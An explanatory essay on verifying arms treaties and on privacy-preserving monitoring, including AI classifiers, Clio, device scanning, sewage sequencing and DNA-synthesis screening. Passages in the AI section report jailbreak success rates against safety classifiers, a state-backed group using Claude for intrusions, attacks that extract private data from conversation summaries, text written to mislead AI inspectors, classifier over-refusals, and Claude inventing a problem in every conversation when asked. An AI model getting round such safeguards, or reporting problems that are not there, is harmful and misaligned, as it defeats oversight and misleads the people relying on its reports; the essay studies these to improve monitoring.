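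Nuclear safeguards try to detect weapon-making before a weapon is finished, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on detecting an explosion after it happens. Its monitoring network has 337 planned facilities, most of them already operating: 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect underwater sound, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces a different mix of seismic waves from an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault. Radioactive xenon in the air can then show that the explosion was nuclear.

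The network recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, although its yield was below a kiloton, and a station in northern Canada detected xenon from it about two weeks later. Much smaller tests may go undetected, especially if the tester muffles the blast in a large underground cavity. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, but only once the treaty enters into force. Of the 44 states that must ratify it first, eight have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The stations collect almost no information about ordinary people, since seismometers cannot identify individuals.

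Inspectors can watch the gate of a missile factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles made this kind of agreement politically possible.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor its exits around the clock. They checked only vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An X-ray scanner could image part of a missile inside its canister, and up to eight times a year the inspectors could have a canister opened. They had no right to enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had equivalent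 rights at a plant in Magna, Utah.

These arrangements lasted 13 years and worked fairly well, though the two sides quarrelled over the scanner in 1990. Gate inspections could not detect a missile made elsewhere, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile at other sites. The treaty ended in 2019, 18 years after the last gate inspection.

Chemical plants are more numerous and have more commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to declare activities involving listed chemicals above certain amounts. Its inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the last state with a declared stockpile finished destroying it in 2023. In a normal year they also make around 240 visits to industrial sites, and any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another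 member state.

A challenge inspection would follow rules of *managed access*. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random selection of buildings instead of seeing them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. If it denies access to protect sensitive information, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

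The restriction on analysis protects a company's formulas, but it also hides any chemical missing from the list. The treaty's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. By the mid-2020s, no member had requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes such an accusation risks a diplomatic quarrel and may embarrass itself if the inspectors find nothing.

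The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory, but limited the resolution of ordinary cameras to 30 centimetres and of radar to 3 metres. That was enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry but not to recognise a face. Each state had to accept only a fixed number of flights a year, received 72 hours' notice of each, and had its own representatives on board. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* treats such overflights as an early form of structured transparency. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

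### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Past nuclear treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers because inspectors could count them. An agreement to dismantle warheads would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes, but any detailed X-ray would reveal secrets that could help others build bombs. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

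The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, for example by picking one at random from a deployed missile. The host will then show that each warhead due for dismantling is identical to it. Neutrons pass through each object and strike an array of detectors behind it. An ordinary reading would be a rough picture of the design, so the host secretly loads every detector with extra counts beforehand. The extra counts are the photographic negative of a genuine warhead, so that the two add up to the same total everywhere. These invented figures show four detectors:

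| Detector | Secret preload | Through a real warhead | Total | Through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 10,300 |
| C | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,300 |
| D | 7,400 | 2,600 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a real warhead, each total is about 10,000, a number both sides agreed on in advance. Random variation in a count that size is typically about 100, so two readings of 10,300 are strong evidence of a fake.

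The host might cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A host with mismatched sets has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught in each round, or about 97 per cent over five rounds. The detectors can use a gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, avoiding electronics that either side might have altered.

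The test proves only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass, so the inspector must have good reason to trust where the reference came from. A failed test also leaks information. In the table, the excess at B and C shows where the fake differs from the real design, and an honest host who misloaded a detector could give away a secret in the same way.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the neutron method by comparing arrangements of metal cubes. Two years later Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian tested a different technique, which uses high-energy photons and a secret foil to disguise the result. It distinguished uranium objects from hoaxes in which lead replaced some or all of the uranium. Both experiments used stand-ins for warheads, and a real warhead would add problems of alignment,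 shielding and access.

### Why biology resists inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate or verification system. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological-weapons programme in history while serving as one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much about the programme's size only after senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

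A programme that large might have been hard to hide from inspectors with the right to visit any laboratory. Iraq provides some evidence for this. United Nations inspectors traced its imports of bacterial growth medium and found that many tonnes had no plausible medical use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. Material accounting worked because Iraq had bought supplies in industrial quantities.

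Such verification would not work against a few people in a small laboratory. Biology has no equivalent of the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, because bacteria multiply. With enough food, a population that doubles every 30 minutes could grow from a milligram to a kilogram in about ten hours. The workers could also sterilise their equipment before an inspector arrived.

Even an intact culture may be weak evidence of a weapons programme, since vaccine researchers also use dangerous organisms, and breweries and drug companies can use the same fermenters. Inspectors could read research plans to learn what the work is for, but they would also see commercial secrets and unpublished ideas. Countries spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger secrets. Even imperfect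 visits would make another large state programme like Biopreparat much harder to conceal, but enforcing a reflection period would also require detecting work in small laboratories.

### Citizens as inspectors

Pasechnik knew things that satellites could not have detected. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project during the Second World War and later campaigned for disarmament, wanted treaties to make systematic use of people like him. He proposed *societal verification*, in which every state would pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority.

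Insiders have supplied important evidence before. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov was arrested after he disclosed Russia's work on new nerve agents in 1992. Exile groups can also help, as when an Iranian opposition organisation publicly identified the Natanz enrichment site in 2002. Rotblat's law might give such people legal protection, but a government that was breaking the treaty could ignore it.

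A duty to report also resembles the methods of a police state. In 1989 the East German security service had about 189,000 informants, more than one for every 90 inhabitants. If one person in 10,000 worldwide made a mistaken or malicious report each year, the system would receive 820,000 such reports, more than 270 times the number of field verifications the IAEA carried out in 2025.

The danger depends heavily on what people may report. Inspectors can refute a false report of a hidden centrifuge hall by visiting the site and taking swipe samples, but no physical test could clear a neighbour accused of planning something terrible. A system could therefore accept reports only about listed materials and sites, send them to a body with no police powers, and protect witnesses without punishing people who stay silent. This would lose some useful tips, including most of those about the small biological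 laboratory, where a colleague's remarks may be the only thing to report.

### The regimes in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems, with inspections to check the numbers (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later the two governments were holding no talks (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

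The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable. American and Chinese officials had met quietly during the year to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Countries can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

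The IAEA has lost track of material it once measured in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But in February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA, 2026). A second war began later that month. By November 2026, the Bushehr power station was the only site inspectors had recently been able to visit, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

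The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 the stock had gone unverified for 17 months. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but that inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

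Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces threats of further attack. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in a June 2026 joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), that Iran plainly can arrange inspections when it wants to. Iran has an obvious motive for concealment, but its stated fear is not absurd, since an inspector's record of where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. States are less likely to declare their sites accurately if they expect the declaration to be used to choose targets.

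### What an activity needs for this model to work

Inspectors need a place to inspect, so the activity must have either a large footprint or a chokepoint. Uranium enrichment has both, and so does missile production, where every missile must pass through a gate, but a bacterial culture may have neither.

The *time to completion* must be longer than detection and response combined. Safeguards agreements mostly address detection. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council until September 2026. A working plant would have needed less time than that to turn 60 per cent enriched uranium into bomb parts.

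*Innocent lookalikes* are acceptable if a physical measurement can distinguish them from prohibited items. An isotope ratio distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material, and an X-ray distinguished two kinds of missile. If the only difference is someone's intent, the method loses most of its privacy advantage.

The model also works only if a missed case can be reversed or tolerated. A 90 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that fears sanctions, and if deterrence fails, other countries face one more nuclear-armed state, which they have survived several times before. The same chance of detection would be much too low for a self-replicating probe or a contagious pathogen. A large launcher or a factory in orbit is conspicuous and slow to build, so inspectors could still guard it with permanent gate monitors, but they would have to start before construction and allow no gaps in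 access like those in Iran.

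## AI systems that watch for one kind of activity

Where arms inspectors have nothing to measure, as in a small biological laboratory, the only evidence of a weapons project may be in messages, notes and conversations, which also contain a great deal of unrelated private information. An AI system could search this material for one forbidden activity, report only a match and erase the rest. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* describes a broader version, a sealed system that would look for several kinds of attack at once.

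### From input to deletion

Suppose a chat service wants to find users seeking help with a biological weapon. It first decides which conversations to examine, perhaps all of them or only those about microbes. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, scores how closely each one resembles the forbidden activity. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a report to a human reviewer, who decides whether the suspicion is justified. The monitor then deletes its copies of the conversations that were not reported, and ideally of those the reviewer clears.

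Privacy depends largely on what the system's reports contain. A report could include a whole conversation, a summary or only an account number, but a reviewer who receives very little may be unable to tell a microbiology student from a poisoner. The threshold for reporting also matters, although even a strict one produces mostly false alarms when real offenders are very rare.

A monitor can also block a request without reporting it, so only the user needs to know that the service refused. This is milder than any report, but the user can still try elsewhere.

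### AI companies and their users

AI companies can monitor their services without collecting anything new, since users' conversations already pass through their computers. In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, 86 per cent succeeded against a model without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent against a model with them. The classifiers also caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run it. In early 2026 Anthropic reported a version that added only about 1 per cent.

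If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 16 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure also gives the company evidence, and the company can close the account.

Cyber misuse is harder to classify, because people who test a network's security make many of the same requests as people who want to break into it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

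These classifiers look for dangers that their designers have described. Anthropic built Clio to find unexpected uses (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst can learn that many people want help debugging code but cannot open their conversations.

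In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These staff read suspicious conversations before acting, because the company does not ban anyone based on Clio's output alone. In one case they found a network of accounts producing material to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

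Clio is much less suited to finding a lone defector. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. For those cases a company still depends on classifiers that judge conversations individually, and these make mistakes. When Anthropic checked its 2024 classifiers with Clio, it found that they had flagged people who wanted advice on their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in one group about unrestrained role play.

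Two privacy tests of Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, reached very different results. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the group descriptions it planned to publish. They identified nobody, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew someone's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and was almost never wrong.

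The results are compatible, because the second test gave the attacker more influence over the system. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access for outside researchers gives people a motive and an opportunity to attempt one, and that only formal guarantees such as differential privacy would be enough. Their argument seems stronger for a system meant to last through a reflection period, since an attack that is impractical today may become practical within a few years.

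Company monitoring also covers only the company's own service. Anyone can download some capable AI models and run them on a private computer, where no provider sees the requests. Monitoring hosted models is therefore useful only for controlling access to help that downloadable models cannot yet give.

### Scanning on people's own devices

Some material never passes through a company's servers in readable form, so a monitor would have to run on people's own phones and computers to reach it. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. According to Apple (2021), each phone would reduce a photo to a short digital fingerprint, designed to survive cropping and resizing, and compare it with an encrypted list. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the result to the upload, but could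 not read the result. Apple could decrypt the matching records only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30 matches. Reviewers would then see low-resolution copies of only those photos and report confirmed cases to a child-safety organisation.

Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical one billion customers with 20,000 innocent photos each, and treats false matches as independent.

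| Matches needed to trigger a review | Innocent customers who would reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 million |
| 2 | 197,000 |
| 3 | 1,300 |
| 5 | Probably none |

With a threshold of 30 matches, an innocent person would need a library of nearly 6 million photos to have even a one-in-a-trillion chance, Apple's target, of reaching it by accident. Errors are not fully independent, however, since people take many similar pictures of the same scene. Educated Guesswork, a blog by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, called the calculation fairly reasonable for accidental errors but useless against someone deliberately creating false matches. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

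The threshold works because people who collect such images tend to have many of them, whereas someone may release a pathogen or launch a self-replicating probe only once.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after heavy criticism and abandoned it in December 2022 (Tsai 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). The company later told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands for bulk surveillance.

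Fourteen computer-security specialists had made a similar case in October 2021. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) argued that scanning on devices is bulk interception, because it searches whole populations without a warrant or suspicion. Apple's supporters could compare a search from which nobody learns anything to a sniffer dog walking past a suitcase. But a scanner on a phone could reach further than a dog at an airport, because it could examine notes that the owner never intended to send to anyone. The paper also pointed out that phones are less secure than company servers, so criminals, foreign governments or a controlling partner might take over the scanner.

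The European Union has argued about a compulsory version since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order message services to scan for known and new child abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. Those services would in practice have had to scan messages on users' devices. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from its version in November 2023, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

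Meanwhile, a temporary 2021 law let companies scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed in April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. A majority of those voting opposed it again on 9 July, but the Council reinstated it two weeks later, until April 2028.

By the autumn, both Parliament and the Council opposed scanning encrypted messages on devices, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Talks on 29 September ended without a deal on unencrypted private messages. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* summarises a leaked paper of 27 November from Ireland, which chairs the Council two terms after Denmark. The paper's proposal would make voluntary scanning permanent and add orders aimed at individual users or parts of a service. In early December, negotiators were preparing for a round on 8 December that they expected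 to be the last (TechRadar's *Chat Control*).

More than 600 scientists urged them to reject indiscriminate scanning. The scientists questioned the accuracy of fingerprint matching and argued that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. An error rate of 3 per cent would be a million times the rate Apple measured for known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, has dismissed such technical objections as misconceptions. It told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

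A scanner can detect known photos by comparing them with a list, but nobody has a list of all the messages in which someone might plan an act forbidden during a reflection period. The monitor would have to judge the meaning of new messages, as a grooming detector does, and would probably make errors at a similar rate.

### Testing sewage instead of people

Many viruses pass from infected people into sewage, so health authorities can look for an outbreak there without examining anyone's phone or body. Most programmes test for known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads short fragments of whatever genetic material a sample contains. Software can then search the results for dangerous sequences, familiar viruses that appear altered, and unknown sequences that become more common each week. In principle, this could reveal a pathogen that nobody has described.

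This is difficult because nearly all the fragments come from something harmless. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project that develops the method, compared data from several sewage studies. It estimated that if 1 per cent of a population caught the Covid-19 virus in a week, between 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments would come from that virus, depending on the study. A laboratory would have to read about 420 million fragments in the best case, and 260 billion in the worst, to collect 100 from the virus. At an assumed price of $700 per billion fragments, sequencing a sample would cost between about $300 and $180,000.

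Laboratories can concentrate the genetic material of chosen virus families before sequencing. The project estimated that this would cut yearly costs 24- to 29-fold for a virus similar to the one that causes Covid-19. It would help much less with a virus unlike any the laboratory had chosen.

Sewage monitoring cannot stop a release, because it detects people who are already infected. If infections double every three days and the laboratory needs a week to return a result, the outbreak grows about fivefold during that week. The warning would be most valuable for a virus that spreads widely before it makes people ill, since hospitals would notice nothing unusual until much later.

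A sewage sample from a treatment plant that serves 500,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a sample from a single building can help identify individuals. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the Covid-19 virus in the sewage of one student residence, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two who were infected without symptoms. The students may well have been glad of this, but sewage also carries traces of illegal drugs, which European researchers already measure city by city. Requiring every sample to come from a large population would protect people much as Clio's minimum group size does.

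### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector could examine a company's research notes on a sealed computer and give a one-word answer. The operator could then erase the notes and the inspector's memory of them, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read. Each party to an agreement could also keep an identical copy of the AI inspector and test it beforehand on thousands of invented cases, which no government would let a rival do with its human inspectors. Copying also makes inspection cheap. At Clio's published cost, summarising a billion conversations would cost about $490,000, although judging each one carefully would cost more.

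However, identical AI inspectors would have the same blind spots. Someone may also write text to mislead the AI that reads it. Annamalai and colleagues consider this an understudied risk for systems that summarise conversations.

Forgetting makes mistakes harder to find, as Anthropic discovered when it let three outside research groups each use Clio to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only totals and descriptions, and some questions that had worked well on public conversations produced misleading categories on private ones. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The company also warned the researchers that Claude, if asked to name a problem in every conversation, would name one even where nothing was wrong. An AI inspector with badly worded instructions could accuse innocent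 people in the same way, and the evidence that would clear them might already be gone. An operator could instead keep a sealed, encrypted copy of flagged material until the time for appeals had passed.

### Proving what the inspector did

Outsiders have little reason to trust an AI inspector unless they can confirm which model ran, on which data and with which instructions. A dishonest operator could submit one model for testing and use another. To prevent this, the parties could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of audited models, combined with cryptographic evidence that an answer came from a registered model and the expected inputs.

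The fingerprint should also cover the instructions, because the same model could be switched from looking for anthrax research to looking for trade-union organisers by changing them. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle establish all this without revealing the data, but they still require a great deal of computation for large models. Chips that sign a record of what they have run may be more practical.

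Neither method proves that the data were complete. A laboratory could give the inspector one set of notes and keep another, as Iraq declared some nuclear work and hid the rest. It is also impossible to prove that every copy of the data has been destroyed. The best precaution is to run the inspector on the owner's premises, allow only the agreed answer to leave, and destroy the storage afterwards.

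Even a monitor that passes all these checks can later be used to look for something else. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions stop a scanner for abuse images from looking for other material that interests a government. Fingerprint-matching software works the same way whether it is matching abuse images or political cartoons. In 2021 EU officials wanted device scanning to cover terrorism as well as child abuse.

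Apple had tried to address this by committing publicly to a single list, containing only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. Every customer worldwide would receive the list as part of the operating system and could compare a code published by Apple with the one on their phone. Outside auditors could confirm that nobody had added entries after the organisations submitted theirs. Apple's reviewers would also look at the matching photos before reporting anyone.

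These measures would have made it very hard to target one dissident secretly. They would have offered much less protection against a government that changed the law openly, or against two governments that agreed on what to add. The published code would also have changed with every legitimate update, and customers could not have checked whether the new entries were really abuse images.

Enforcing a reflection period might be easier, because the list of forbidden acts could be short, public and rarely revised, so any change would attract attention. In biology, however, a detailed public list of dangerous sequences might help an attacker, so the authorities might publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. If the monitor is a language model, its list could consist of ordinary sentences that anyone can read. How much it reports would then depend on the wording, since "an order for smallpox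 DNA" covers very few people and "preparations for a catastrophe" could cover a great many.

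## DNA synthesizers that refuse dangerous orders

Unlike a monitor that reads messages, a machine that refuses to carry out a forbidden act does not have to judge what the user intends, because it refuses a careless student and a would-be mass murderer alike. Nobody has to watch the user, and if the machine sends no report, nobody else learns that it refused. This works only for acts that need a particular kind of machine. Making an engineered pathogen is often such an act, since it may require a DNA synthesizer, which builds genetic material to order.

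### Photocopiers and drones

Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. The notes of dozens of countries carry a pattern of small rings, and the copier stops when its software detects that pattern. Few people object, because hardly anyone has a good reason to copy a banknote perfectly. The restriction mainly stops amateurs, since professional counterfeiters can use a printing press.

Drones made by the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, used satellite positioning to avoid forbidden areas. For more than a decade, they would not take off near a major airport unless the pilot had obtained an unlocking code. In January 2025, four days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. The company said this returned control to operators, who are legally responsible for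 their flights.

The blocks still worked, but American law had never required them, so DJI could remove them with a software update. If a lock is voluntary, its manufacturer could remove it just as quickly during a reflection period.

In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) compare DNA synthesizers with printers that reject banknotes, and name three complications. Biologists regularly discover new dangerous viruses, so the list of forbidden sequences needs frequent updates. Someone who extracted the list from a machine might learn how to do harm, whereas the pattern on a banknote is of little use to a counterfeiter. The sequences customers order may be valuable trade secrets, so the check must keep them private.

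### Why synthesis is a chokepoint

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order encodes genetic instructions. A synthesizer adds bases one at a time in the order the user specifies, producing short strands that laboratories can join into genes. Researchers use synthetic DNA for many purposes, including developing vaccines and cancer treatments.

In 2002 scientists made the first infectious virus from synthetic DNA, at a cost of more than $10 per base pair, the unit of length for double-stranded DNA. According to Baum and colleagues, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, so a gene of 1,000 base pairs that would have cost over $10,000 then would cost around $10 now. Over the same period, the number of people with the necessary skills grew from dozens to many thousands.

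Anyone can download the published genetic sequences of many viruses, and AI models can help design new ones, but a digital sequence cannot infect anyone. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis a critical point of control because it turns digital designs into physical material. Synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Turning synthetic DNA into a working pathogen takes further laboratory skill.

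A laboratory can order DNA from a company or make it on a benchtop synthesizer. A company sees the sequence, knows the customer's name and address, and can ask questions before it ships anything. A benchtop user can type in a sequence and make the DNA without any outsider knowing. Some customers buy the machines for this privacy, to protect their trade secrets. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) describes benchtop equipment as increasingly common in modern laboratories.

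Bostrom's proposal to leave synthesis to a few monitored providers would give inspectors only a few sites to watch. But governments would have to take away the machines that laboratories already own, and without further safeguards the providers would see much of the world's unpublished biological research. Laboratories could keep their equipment if the check were built into each machine and owners could not remove it.

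### How companies screen an order

Companies usually screen an order in three steps, starting with software that compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match does not prove that the sequence is dangerous, because harmful organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives. The free program described in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* therefore uses several methods, one of which identifies the regulated organism that a sequence most resembles.

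The company also checks whether the customer exists, whether they belong to a real institution and whether that institution has a reason to work with the material.

If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer for an explanation or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, who supervises work with dangerous organisms. The company then fills, delays or rejects the order. These reviewers see much less of anyone's life than the officers in Bostrom's panopticon would, but they do see what a scientist is working on.

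Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. By 2024 its members were voluntarily screening an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. According to RAND, this arrangement is fragile because each company pays for its own screening while everyone shares the benefit. A company that skips the checks can charge less, and even firms that value screening have less reason to keep paying for it.

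### Checking a sequence without seeing it

SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues built, replaces most of the human work with automatic comparison. It also aims to hide each order from the people who run the hazard database, and to hide the hazard list from customers.

A public scrambling formula would protect short DNA sequences no better than it would protect the phone numbers in the intersection warrant. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key held by separate computers called key servers.

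The calculation adds a step to the warrant's order-independent encryption. With the same toy numbers (remainders after division by 23), the synthesizer cubes a fragment coded as 5 and sends the result, 10, to a key server, which raises it to a secret power, the seventh, and returns 14. The synthesizer then undoes its cubing by taking the fifteenth power and gets 17. This is also the seventh power of 5, so the synthesizer has the correct code for its fragment without knowing the secret power, and the key server never receives the 5. The hazard database contains only numbers coded with the same secret power. If 17 is among them, the fragment matches a hazard.

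The real system uses far larger numbers and repeats this for every short stretch of an order. The key servers limit how many codes they issue, so nobody can try every possible sequence.

Anyone who stole the secret key could uncover both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can do the calculation together, but the shares on one or two servers reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

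If an order is harmless, the database operator learns its length and possibly whether parts of it also appear in other customers' orders. If the order matches a hazard, the operator learns which coded entries it matched. The synthesizer receives a signed, dated record that someone can later use to prove that the order was screened and against which version of the list.

Legitimate researchers sometimes need dangerous sequences. A laboratory developing a bird-flu vaccine can ask its biosafety officer for a digital certificate that exempts the strains it studies. Its members prove their identity with a physical security key costing $20 to $30, or with a one-time code. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact of each exempted order, so these researchers get much less privacy than everyone else.

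At the time of the 2024 paper, every hazard in the database was already public. Scientists could add unpublished threats without telling even the system's operators, and the encryption would matter more if they did. But a hidden list is hard to audit, so if someone added the sequence of a competitor's patented gene, outsiders might find out only when a customer complained about a refusal.

### How many harmless orders it blocked

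The team tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter strands, totalling over 67 million base pairs, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system cleared more than 99 per cent of the sequences and would have denied 0.41 per cent, or roughly 600.

About 6 million of the base pairs encoded computer files, which some companies store as DNA. These sequences have no biological purpose, so any match would have been accidental, and none matched. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Baum and colleagues therefore report zero random false alarms.

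The system could still inconvenience legitimate scientists, who presumably made up nearly all the people who asked for the denied genes. More than a third of those genes came from relatives of the listed pathogens. Virtually all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals, and the paper argues that laboratories working with them should already have permission.

Baum and colleagues estimate that the system would deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, or 36,500 a year. That is less than one two-hundredth of the false flags in the earlier example of universal surveillance. The number is much lower because few people order DNA, and even fewer order anything resembling a dangerous virus. A biosafety officer can also usually resolve a denial by confirming that the laboratory has approval, with no need to search anyone's home.

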